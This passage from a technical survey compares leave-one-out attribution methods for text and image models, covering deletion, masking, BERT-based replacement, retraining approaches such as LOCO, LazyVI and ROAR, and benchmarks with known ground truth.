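where $p(w \mid x_{-i})$ is BERT's probability for the word $w$ in the gap and $f(x_{-i}, w)$ is the classifier's output with $w$ there. An improbable replacement hardly affects the result. In the "great fun" sentence, putting "not" in place of the comma lowers the output to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a likelihood of 0.002, so it moves the average by only about 0.001.

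BERT's vocabulary has over 30,000 entries, and the classifier must run once for each one tried as a replacement. Kim and colleagues therefore skip words with a likelihood below 0.00001, while Harbecke and Alt draw 100 samples for each position. Both approaches still take far more runs per score than deletion, which takes one.

Harbecke and Alt measured how much the choice of removal method matters. They explained the predictions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and calculated Pearson's correlation between the scores from replacement and those from two simpler procedures.

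| Task | Replacement and deletion | Replacement and unknown-word token |
|---|---|---|
| Inference between two sentences | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.25 | 0.21 |

A method that reproduced the deletion scores perfectly would therefore have an average correlation of only 0.52 with the replacement scores on film reviews. Someone who used replacement as the reference might dismiss the method as a poor approximation of LOO. The correlation for grammar is low because deletion often makes a sentence ungrammatical, while BERT tends to fill the gap with something that fits.

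One of their reviews shows what the two procedures measure. RoBERTa correctly classified "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending." as negative. Deleting "forced" barely changes the prediction, since "condescending" is still there. But replacing it with "beautiful", a word generated by BERT, lowered the probability of "negative" to 0.00014, and replacing it with "warm" lowered it to 0.0007. Replacement therefore gives "forced" a high score, which includes the effect of the praise that BERT added. That score compares "forced" with other words the reviewer could have written, while deletion compares it with having no word there.

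Kim and colleagues reported better results with replacement than with zeros. Words that human annotators had tagged as neutral got an average score of 0.053 with replacement and 0.175 with zeros, which suggests that replacement removed some of the noise. They also replaced up to a fifth of the words in each review, most important first, and measured how fast the classifier's confidence fell. The area under the confidence curve, where smaller is better, was 0.497 for replacement, 0.528 for zeros and 0.517 for the unknown-word token. They did not include plain deletion in the comparison.

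### The case for plain deletion

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) added it. Kim and colleagues' test used BERT to replace words, just as the winning method did, so *Double Trouble* ran the test with and without BERT. The table gives the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better.

| Data | How the test removes words | Averaging over replacements | Zeros (padding) | Unknown-word token | Deletion |
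|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT replaces them | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| Film reviews | deletion | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
| Inference | BERT replaces them | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| Inference | deletion | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |

Averaging over replacements performs better whenever the test replaces words, and deletion performs better whenever the test deletes them. Kim and colleagues' comparison is therefore weak evidence for their method, because the test favors scores computed with the same kind of removal. The same bias can affect any comparison of LOO with a lower-compute method that was tuned on a different kind of removal.

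Pham and colleagues then compared the words that deletion and replacement each identified as important with the words that people had marked. Deletion overlapped more with the human highlights on all three datasets, scoring 0.276 against replacement's 0.238 on film reviews and 0.089 against 0.044 on questions about longer passages. Replacement had higher precision on the reviews. As with AttriBoT's human-marked evidence, these results support deletion only indirectly, because people and classifiers may rely on different words.

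A more basic criticism follows from the formula. One of the possible replacements is the original word, which changes nothing. If BERT gives the original word a probability of $q$, then

$$f(x) - f(x_{-i}) = (1-q) \times (\text{average change over all other words}).$$

In the phrase "a good stepping stone", BERT predicts "stepping" with a probability of 0.9793, so the word's score can be at most 0.021, even if the classifier depends on it completely. For "hot" in "hot air balloons", which BERT predicts with a probability of 0.9997, the limit is 0.0003. Kim and colleagues use log-odds, which raise the limit when the classifier is very confident. If the classifier's confidence is 0.99, "stepping" could score up to 1.6 in base-2 log-odds, but "hot" could score only up to 0.04.

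A near-zero score for "hot" makes sense, since anyone who reads "air balloons" can guess the missing word. The score measures how much information the word adds to its context, but it is a poor measure of what the classifier uses. Pham and colleagues gave the classifier's last layer random weights three times, and the scores of such predictable words stayed near zero each time. BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset, so the problem affects a large share of words.

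They also doubt that deleting a single word makes an input strange enough to need a remedy. Single deletions lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on film reviews, 4.9 on inference and 1.1 on the longer passages. LIME, like ContextCite, fits a simple model to many random removals. It deletes about half the words at a time, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Accuracy is a coarse check, because a deletion can change a probability, and therefore a LOO score, without changing the predicted label. Still, the contrast suggests that the objection to unusual inputs applies more strongly to methods that remove many features together than to LOO. Filling the gaps with BERT made LIME slightly but consistently better in tests that retrained the classifier, but did not improve its agreement with human highlights.

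### A score that averages inside the language model

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, extend the averaging idea to generated text without a second model such as BERT. Let $r$ be the response, $p$ the prompt, and $p^{(w)}$ the same prompt with token $w$ at position $\mu$. The score of the token at that position is

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_w P(r \mid p^{(w)})\, B(w)}.$$

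The prompt keeps its length, and only the token at one position varies. $B(w)$ is the probability of $w$ at that position given the rest of the prompt. A language model normally predicts each token only from earlier ones, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to include the later ones. They multiply the probability of $w$ given the preceding text by the probability of the following text given the preceding text and $w$, then divide by the sum of these products over the vocabulary. The method has no settings to choose, but it requires long sums. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 40-token prompt has two million altered versions.

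They tried it on eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and seven short prompts. A negative score means that the model would have given its own response a higher probability with other tokens in that position. One prompt began with the label "Passage", which Llama 3.2 1B splits into two tokens, and the second had a negative score. The response was more likely with a token that turned the label into "Passentence". When the researchers made that change, or wrote "Sentence", the model's rambling answer about a space probe's launch date became coherent. Negative scores can therefore help someone rewrite a prompt, but seven prompts are too few to show how often this works.

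Predictable tokens are a problem here too, because their scores can't be high. The denominator is a sum that includes the original token, so the sum is at least $P(r \mid p)\,B(p_\mu)$ and the score can't exceed $\log(1/B(p_\mu))$. A score of 3.5, like that of the first sentence in the museum example, is possible only for a token with a probability of 3% or less in its context. This helps explain why, in the newer models, scores near zero mostly belonged to tokens with few plausible alternatives.

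### Getting the model used to removals

Hase and colleagues looked for the removal procedure that disturbs a model least. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets, removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words, and measured how much accuracy fell under each of five procedures. Masking attention and substituting the mask token reduced accuracy least. With RoBERTa on film reviews, deleting words and closing the gap lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than masking attention did. With BERT on the same reviews, replacing words with zeros lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask token did.

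Averaging over replacements was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best procedure, which is surprising for a method designed to produce natural text. When most of a sentence is missing, BERT may well fill it in with words that point to a different label. The loss of accuracy would then come from the new content rather than from unnatural text. The test also removes far more than one feature, so its ranking of procedures may not hold for LOO.

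They recommend instead showing the model such inputs during training. For every training example, they add a copy that keeps a random 5% to 50% of the words and has the same label. Accuracy on normal inputs fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on the reduced inputs improved by up to 22.9 points. The differences between procedures almost disappeared.

Training on reduced inputs also changed the scores. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, Hase and colleagues searched at random for sets of words whose removal lowers the model's confidence. The best sets lowered it by 56 points in ordinary models but by only 32 in models trained on reduced inputs. They conclude that part of the larger drop came from the unfamiliar inputs. The specially trained models may also have learned to rely on different words, so unfamiliar inputs may not explain the whole 24-point difference.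 Retraining a model already in use would also change the model that needs explaining.

### Retraining without the feature

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance removes the feature before training. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), which proposes the measure, starts from the error of the refitted model $\hat\mu_{-j}$ minus that of the full model $\hat\mu$ on a single new case:

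$$\Delta_j = |Y - \hat\mu_{-j}(X)| - |Y - \hat\mu(X)|.$$

If a house sells for \$300,000 and the full model predicts \$310,000, the model's error is \$10,000. If the model trained without floor area predicts \$340,000, its error is \$40,000, so the excess error is \$30,000. Unlike a LOO score, the excess error requires the true outcome. Neither model receives an unusual input, because the second was trained without floor area.

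With $p$ features, the researcher trains $p+1$ models, so a table with 100 columns needs 101. *iLOCO* (2025), which extends LOCO to interactions between features, avoids the separate refits by training many small models on random subsets of the rows and columns. It uses the models that lack a feature in place of one refitted without it. Retraining has no obvious equivalent for a language model's prompt, because a sentence in a user's document is not a column in the training data.

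Retraining without a feature measures its importance in the data rather than its importance to the fixed model, as Li and colleagues' experiment with word vectors showed. In *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022) calculate the difference for a linear model with two features, each with variance 1, whose correlation is $\rho$. If the first has a coefficient of 1.5, replacing it with its average while keeping the model fixed raises the squared error by $1.5^2 = 2.25$, whatever the correlation. Retraining without it raises the error by $2.25(1-\rho^2)$, which is only 0.43 when $\rho = 0.9$, because the second feature partly replaces the first. Gao and colleagues call 2.25 an overestimate because they want to know how the feature relates to the outcome. They accept that substitution is better suited to measuring a feature's effect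 on a given model, and 2.25 is the correct value for that purpose.

### The ROAR benchmark

Hooker and colleagues used retraining to judge attribution methods for images. In their benchmark, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), a method ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance. The researchers replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, train a network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced.

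Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three image collections, including the large ImageNet. With five levels of removal and five training runs for each, they trained $18 \times 5 \times 3 \times 5 = 1{,}350$ networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares only eight methods with three runs each, but this still required 120 trainings per dataset, which was too many to include ImageNet.

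Removing pixels at random shows how much retraining matters. On ImageNet, the original network was 76.68% accurate. With 90% of the pixels replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information needed, but the original network could not use it. This is strong evidence that a fixed network's drop in accuracy when many pixels are removed is a poor measure of how informative those pixels were. The evidence is weaker for LOO, which changes one feature and leaves the rest of the image intact.

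By this standard, the basic gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients, were no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one the scores came from. The test measures how well a method finds pixels that any network of that type needs, so a method could fail it and still describe the original network accurately. They also note that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is gone. ROAR therefore shares LOO's difficulty with duplicates, though repeating the test at several levels of removal can show when the last copy is gone.

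*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that retraining can also introduce new clues, because the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a method marks exactly the pixels that make up a bird, the grey patch has the shape of a bird, and the network may recognize it. An accurate method could then get a poor result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR towards blurry attributions.

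Pham and colleagues applied ROAR to words in film reviews, where they could include LOO. Accuracy was 92.6% with no words removed. After they removed the top 10% of words and retrained, it was 74.6% with LOO by deletion, 76.2% with averaging over replacements and 89.2% with random words. The difference between deletion and averaging was statistically significant when 10% of words were removed, but not at 20% or 30%. Both rankings evidently find words that carry the sentiment, and averaging has no clear advantage over the simpler deletion.

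### Approximating the retrained model

Gao and colleagues' method, LazyVI, trains the full network once and estimates how its parameters would change if it had to do without a feature. For each feature $j$, the program

1. replaces the feature with its average in all the training cases;
2. records the errors the full network now makes;
3. finds the small change in the parameters that best corrects these errors, treating the output as a linear function of the parameters;
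4. applies the change and measures the new error on separate test cases.

If $h_\theta$ is the trained network and $X_i^{(j)}$ is case $i$ with feature $j$ averaged out, the third step chooses the change $\omega$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left[Y_i - h_\theta(X_i^{(j)}) - \omega \cdot \nabla_\theta h_\theta(X_i^{(j)})\right]^2 + \lambda \lVert\omega\rVert^2.$$

The last term penalizes large changes. Because the problem is linear in $\omega$, a program can solve it directly, without another long training run. The gradient here is with respect to the network's parameters, whereas first-order estimates of LOO use the gradient with respect to the input.

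Gao and colleagues prove that the error of the estimated importance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so using four times as many cases halves the error. The proof assumes a wide network, a penalty $\lambda$ that grows like $\sqrt{n}$, and a full network whose gradients can represent the correction. In practice, the estimates were much less accurate when Gao and colleagues started from random parameters instead of trained ones.

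In a simulation with four features and 1,000 cases, LazyVI and full retraining both had little bias, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true importance about 95% of the time. LazyVI took 0.6 seconds, while retraining took 7.5 seconds. With 100 features and a nonlinear outcome, the true values were unknown, so Gao and colleagues used retraining as the reference. LazyVI's estimates were closer to the retraining estimates than those from linear regression or a random forest.

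They also predicted winter rainfall in the southwestern United States from ten measures of ocean temperature, some of which were almost identical. Replacing measures with their averages without retraining the network gave two of the overlapping El Niño measures far more importance than retraining did, while LazyVI's estimates stayed close to those from retraining. LazyVI saved less time in a ROAR test with 220 ocean locations, at 1.8 seconds compared with 3.2.

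These were small networks with two or three layers. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) again finds scores close to those from retraining, but warns that the calculation uses a matrix with a row and a column for every training case. For 100,000 cases, that is 10 billion numbers, or 80 gigabytes at eight bytes each. For larger networks, Gao and colleagues suggest briefly continuing ordinary training from the full network's parameters instead. On handwritten digits, a single step gave nearly the same accuracy as full retraining in a fifth of the time, though they have no proof that this works in general.

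## Tests of leave-one-out where the answer is known another way

Researchers could choose more easily between deletion, masking and replacement if they knew in advance which features a model uses. For a trained network they usually don't, even when they designed the data themselves. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on just two pictures. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other had a round shape in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both correctly. It was still 100% accurate when shown only the edge shapes, but only 50% accurate, the same as guessing, when shown only the central ones. A benchmark that counted the central shapes as relevant would have penalized any method that correctly ignored them.

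### A network with hand-set weights

To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues set every weight by hand. In their multi-colour task, the network receives a picture with four patches of different colours on a dark grey background and names the colour with the most pixels. Its basic operation is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For a whole number $x$, the function

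$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>N}(x)$ from $I_{>N-1}(x)$ gives a detector $I_N(x)$, which is 1 only when $x$ is exactly $N$. A pixel's colour consists of three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, so a detector for the colour $(R, G, B)$ is

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big).$$

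An orange detector outputs 1 for a pixel with exactly the values (255, 127, 0). If any value differs, the sum is at most 2 and the detector outputs 0. Later layers count the detections for each colour, and a final step converts the counts into probabilities. Pixels of the winning colour support the answer, pixels of the other three colours count against it, and background pixels have no effect.

Trained networks often respond unpredictably to unfamiliar inputs, so the researchers built a similar weakness into their network. Any colour outside the network's list activates extra channels with random connections to the counting layers. Black is one of these colours, although it looks almost the same as the background.

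Suppose a picture has 300 red pixels. Replacing one of them with the background colour lowers the red count to 299, so the pixel's leave-one-out score is 1. If the researcher uses black instead, the extra channels might add 7 to the count, making the score $300 - 306 = -6$. A background pixel replaced with black would then score −7, although its true importance is 0.

Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by F1, which here combines the share of attribution that falls on relevant pixels with how fully the scores cover those pixels. Occlusion, which is LOO for patches of an image, came sixth. They also ranked the methods with two common removal tests. The deletion test blackens pixels in order of their scores and records how the probability of the correct class changes, while the insertion test adds pixels to a black picture. The paper reports Spearman correlations with the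 F1 ranking of 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion. Correlations calculated from its printed ranks would be −0.36 and −0.19, so the exact figures are doubtful, but agreement is poor either way. Integrated Gradients came first in both removal tests and seventh by F1.

With the built-in weakness switched off, the reported correlations rose to 0.42 and 0.61, and occlusion ranked second. The F1 score in that comparison counts pixels for and against the answer together, so the two ranks are not strictly comparable. Occlusion met the paper's minimum F1 of 0.5 with the true background colour but not with black. The paper is inconsistent about which colour the sixth-placed version used.

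These results test how researchers carry out LOO more than they test LOO itself, because the known answer also depends on removing pixels. Zhang and colleagues call a pixel relevant if adding it to the background, or removing it, changes the output. LOO would therefore find every winning pixel if it removed one pixel at a time, used the right background colour, and took the pixel count as the output measure. The ranked version removed squares of 5 × 5 pixels. About half the pixels inside each patch are background, so removing a square gives credit to both background and non-background pixels. The output measure also matters. If red leads by 50 pixels, removing one red pixel lowers the red count by exactly one but makes no visible difference to the probability of red, which is already very close to 1.

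A second hand-built network counts the white pixels in a black image and outputs the remainder when that count is divided by 30. Black is the true background here. The reported correlations were 0.94 for insertion and 0.98 for deletion. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt both tests to compare images that differ by a single pixel, because removing 30 white pixels at once leaves the remainder unchanged.

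One hand-built network is enough to refute the claim that a method works on every network. The size of the error depends on how the designers connected the extra channels, so the result doesn't show how often the method fails this way on trained networks. The study also covers only image networks, none of them transformers.

### One set of photographs with two sets of labels

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, used ordinary trained networks, for which they knew only which model relies more on a given feature. They pasted objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, making 1,000 pictures for each combination. They then trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same pictures for both. The first classifier should therefore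 rely on the object far more than the second does.

They checked this by removal. The table gives each classifier's accuracy, where guessing would give about 10%.

| Test pictures | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

The labels predict this pattern without any removal, so the agreement is evidence that removal can identify what a trained network relies on. The result also bears on the objection to unusual inputs, because neither classifier had trained on objects against plain grey, yet the object classifier did slightly better on them. Unusual inputs evidently need not ruin a prediction, at least when the removed region is irrelevant to the task.

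However, the check removes a whole object or a whole scene and averages over many pictures, so it provides little evidence about the LOO score of a small patch in one photograph. Yang and Kim used removal only to confirm their design, and occlusion is not among the seven methods they then tested.

In a finer-grained version, they trained ten scene classifiers and varied how many of the ten scene classes contained a dog, always including bamboo forests. A dog identifies a bamboo forest completely if no other class has dogs, but gives no clue to the scene if every class does. When dogs appeared in one to six classes, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 points. When they appeared in seven or more, removing it changed that accuracy by no more than 2 points.

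The direction is as expected, but the decline is far from gradual. A dog found in one class is a much better clue than a dog found in six, yet the drops were 19 and 14 points respectively, possibly because the bamboo was usually enough by itself. The first of these classifiers still recognized 78% of the bamboo forests without the dog, so removal may have understated how useful the dog would be alone, as it does with other redundant features. The design can't show whether this is right, because it sets only the order in which the dog should matter to the ten classifiers, not the size of the effect. Yang and Kim don't guarantee that a method that passes their tests will be right about natural photographs, though they expect one that fails an easy test to fail harder ones too.

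### Teaching a model what the passages contain

A language model may not need a passage because its weights already contain the same information, which removing text from the prompt cannot change. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, by Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, varies this knowledge by comparing a base model with a copy trained further (fine-tuned) on a known collection of cybersecurity documents. Without any context, Llama 3 8B answered 42.2% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly before fine-tuning and 76.6% afterwards. Qwen3 8B went from 53.8% to 96.8%.

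If a model has already memorized a fact, the sentence that states it gets a low LOO score, as in the earlier case of the opening year. If fine-tuning raised the probability of "1931" without the sentence from 0.02 to 0.88, while the probability with it stayed at 0.90, the sentence's score would fall from about 3.8 to 0.02, even though it would still state the fact that supports the answer. Trinh and colleagues distinguish the contribution of a passage's text from the contribution of the knowledge it carries, and removal measures only the first.

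Tests based on removal can't expose the difference. If an evaluator suspected that 0.02 was too low and removed the sentence to check, the probability of the response would hardly change, so the low score would look correct. The top-$k$ drop and the linear datamodeling score both test by removal, and all their runs leave the model's memory intact.

The researchers therefore built a dataset of 1,987 questions, each with six passages. Three passages come from the documents used for fine-tuning and three from a collection that they kept out of it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, chose passages relevant to the question and joined them into one document, with the source of each part still marked. Four measures then compare the methods:

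- The **base-model score** uses the model before fine-tuning. It combines how much of the accuracy gained from the full context the top-ranked passages recover alone with how much of that gain disappears when they are removed.
- **Consistency** is the agreement between a method's rankings on the base model and on the fine-tuned one, with most weight on the top places.
- The **preservation score** combines the base-model score and consistency, so a method can't do well by producing the same wrong ranking twice.
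- **Source separation** is the share of passages that a method correctly labels as supplying new information or as covered by the weights. Guessing gives 0.5.

The study tests four methods. It runs AttriBoT as exact LOO, without the shortcuts. Here TracLLM omits Shapley values and uses its other two scores, and ContextCite uses random removals as before. TokenShapley compares the model's internal vectors for the response with those for the context, without removing any text, and divides the credit with a formula based on Shapley values.

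| Method | Base-model score, top passage: Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B | Consistency: Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriBoT (exact LOO) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TracLLM | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| TokenShapley | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

TracLLM found the most useful passages before fine-tuning, but its rankings were among the least consistent. Its preservation scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.47 across all models and numbers of top passages, compared with 0.28 to 0.45 for LOO. On Qwen3 32B, the passage that LOO ranked first recovered 56% of the gain alone, but removing it lost only 7%, presumably because other passages contained the same information. Small differences on Llama mean little because, for three of the four methods, every recovery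 and loss figure is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests few questions or heavily rounded accuracies.

Two unrelated rankings of six passages would score about 0.3 on this consistency measure, so on the smaller models LOO's ranking after fine-tuning had little to do with its ranking before. Part of the change may not be an error in LOO, because fine-tuning corrected many answers and the new answers may be supported by different passages.

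Source separation was close to chance for every method and model, with a best result of 0.52 for TokenShapley on Llama. On the two smaller models, no cut-off between the two labels did much better than guessing, so the choice of cut-off alone doesn't explain the poor results.

The study's design makes that result likely, so it counts less against LOO. The researchers scored source separation only on questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly with no context. For such a question, the model may not need any of the six passages, including the three it has never seen. The labels record which passages were in the fine-tuning data, not which passages the response depended on. In *Cited but Unused*, by contrast, Abbas and colleagues labelled claims by whether the model changed its answer when they changed the passage, and LOO did somewhat better than chance.

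The study also reports removal tests on standard datasets, which rank the methods differently from preservation scores. Trinh and colleagues argue that removal tests favour methods that work by similar removals, which seems right. But one comparison is hard to interpret. On HotpotQA with Llama 3 8B, the reported drop from removing the top source was 41.66 for ContextCite and 23.29 for AttriBoT. Since no method can beat exact LOO when only one source is removed, the two methods can't have been tested on the same responses and sources.

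### Whether a score near zero is a mistake

LOO's near-zero score can be defended as correct, because the fine-tuned model would have given the same response without the passage and so did not need it. Trinh and colleagues require a good method to keep a supporting passage's score high even after the model has learned its content. Exact LOO will necessarily fail that requirement, and the failure will be clearer the better the fine-tuning works.

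Which side is right depends on the user's purpose. Someone shortening a prompt to save computation can safely drop a passage the model does not need, if they check for duplicates. Someone verifying an answer needs to know whether the passage supports it. Trinh and colleagues call this corroborative attribution, and a person or program can check it by comparing the passage with the claim, without running the original model. It is a mistake to use a LOO score for verification and discard good evidence because its score is low.

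Running the model once more with no context can show when low LOO scores are ambiguous. If the response remains likely, the passages may be irrelevant, or the model may have learned the same information in training. The extra run doesn't show which explanation applies to a given passage.

Fine-tuning gives the researchers control they would not have over a commercial model's original training data, which is rarely public, but they acknowledge that it is only a stand-in for that training. A few passes over a small collection may store facts differently from the original training. The base models also already knew some of the answers, since their accuracy without context was 42.2% and 53.8%, so some of the passages kept out of fine-tuning may have contained nothing new to them. The study is good evidence that learning a passage's content changes removal scores, but weaker evidence about how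 often this happens in ordinary use, which depends on how much of people's documents the models already know.

### Resetting tokens in diffusion language models

Another test is whether features with high LOO scores are the right ones to change. Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, studied diffusion language models, which start with masked positions and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. Such a model can fill in its answer before it finishes its reasoning. If new evidence then arrives, masking the answer so that the model must fill it in again may not help, because the reasoning already written can lead it back to the old answer.

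In the main experiment on this point, Liao and Li had two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, answer 50 multiple-choice questions from HotpotQA. The correct supporting sentences appeared at step 20 of 32. At step 24, Liao and Li masked the answer and calculated a LOO score for each of the 64 reasoning tokens. The score was the absolute change in the log-probability of the model's earlier answer when that token was left out.

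They then masked the highest-scoring tokens together with the answer and had the model fill in the gaps. The table compares its accuracy with the average for five randomly chosen sets of tokens of the same size.

| Reasoning tokens reset | Highest LOO scores | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the answer | 46% | 46% |
| 16 of 64 | 49% | 46% |
| 32 of 64 | 66% | 49% |
| 48 of 64 | 70% | 59% |
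| All 64 | 99% | 99% |

When half of the tokens were reset, choosing them by LOO ranking beat choosing them at random by 16.8 points (95% interval 9.0 to 25.2). It also beat resetting the most recently written half, which gave 55%. This is unusually direct evidence for LOO, because the ranking is scored by whether the model then reaches the correct answer. The objection about unusual inputs is also weak here, since these models learn to fill in masked positions during training.

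In the last row, resetting the 16 tokens with the lowest scores along with the other 48 raised accuracy from 70% to 99%. Each of those 16 tokens hardly mattered while the rest of the reasoning was present, but together they could still steer the model back towards its old answer, which a ranking of single tokens can't show.

Another experiment suggests that token order also matters. On 150 other questions, Liao and Li gave three models correct evidence but replaced their reasoning with text from a run that had received false evidence. Accuracy was 54.0% with that text intact and 86.2% when they shuffled its tokens. The misleading effect therefore came largely from the order of the tokens, which scores for individual tokens cannot fully describe.

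A full reset also makes a model more likely to follow the evidence present, whether true or false. In the 50-question experiment, false evidence led the two models to the wrong option 93% of the time after a full reset, compared with 64% when only the answer was reset. The accuracy gains in the table thus measure how readily the model follows evidence, and accuracy rose because that evidence was true.

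How much the old reasoning matters varies between models. When the task was to write a short answer rather than choose an option, resetting the reasoning as well as the answer added 46 and 63 points for two of the models and 1 point for the third. Ordinary language models write from left to right and do not change words they have already written. The nearest equivalent for them would be to delete parts of the written reasoning and let the model continue from there, but Liao and Li did not test this.
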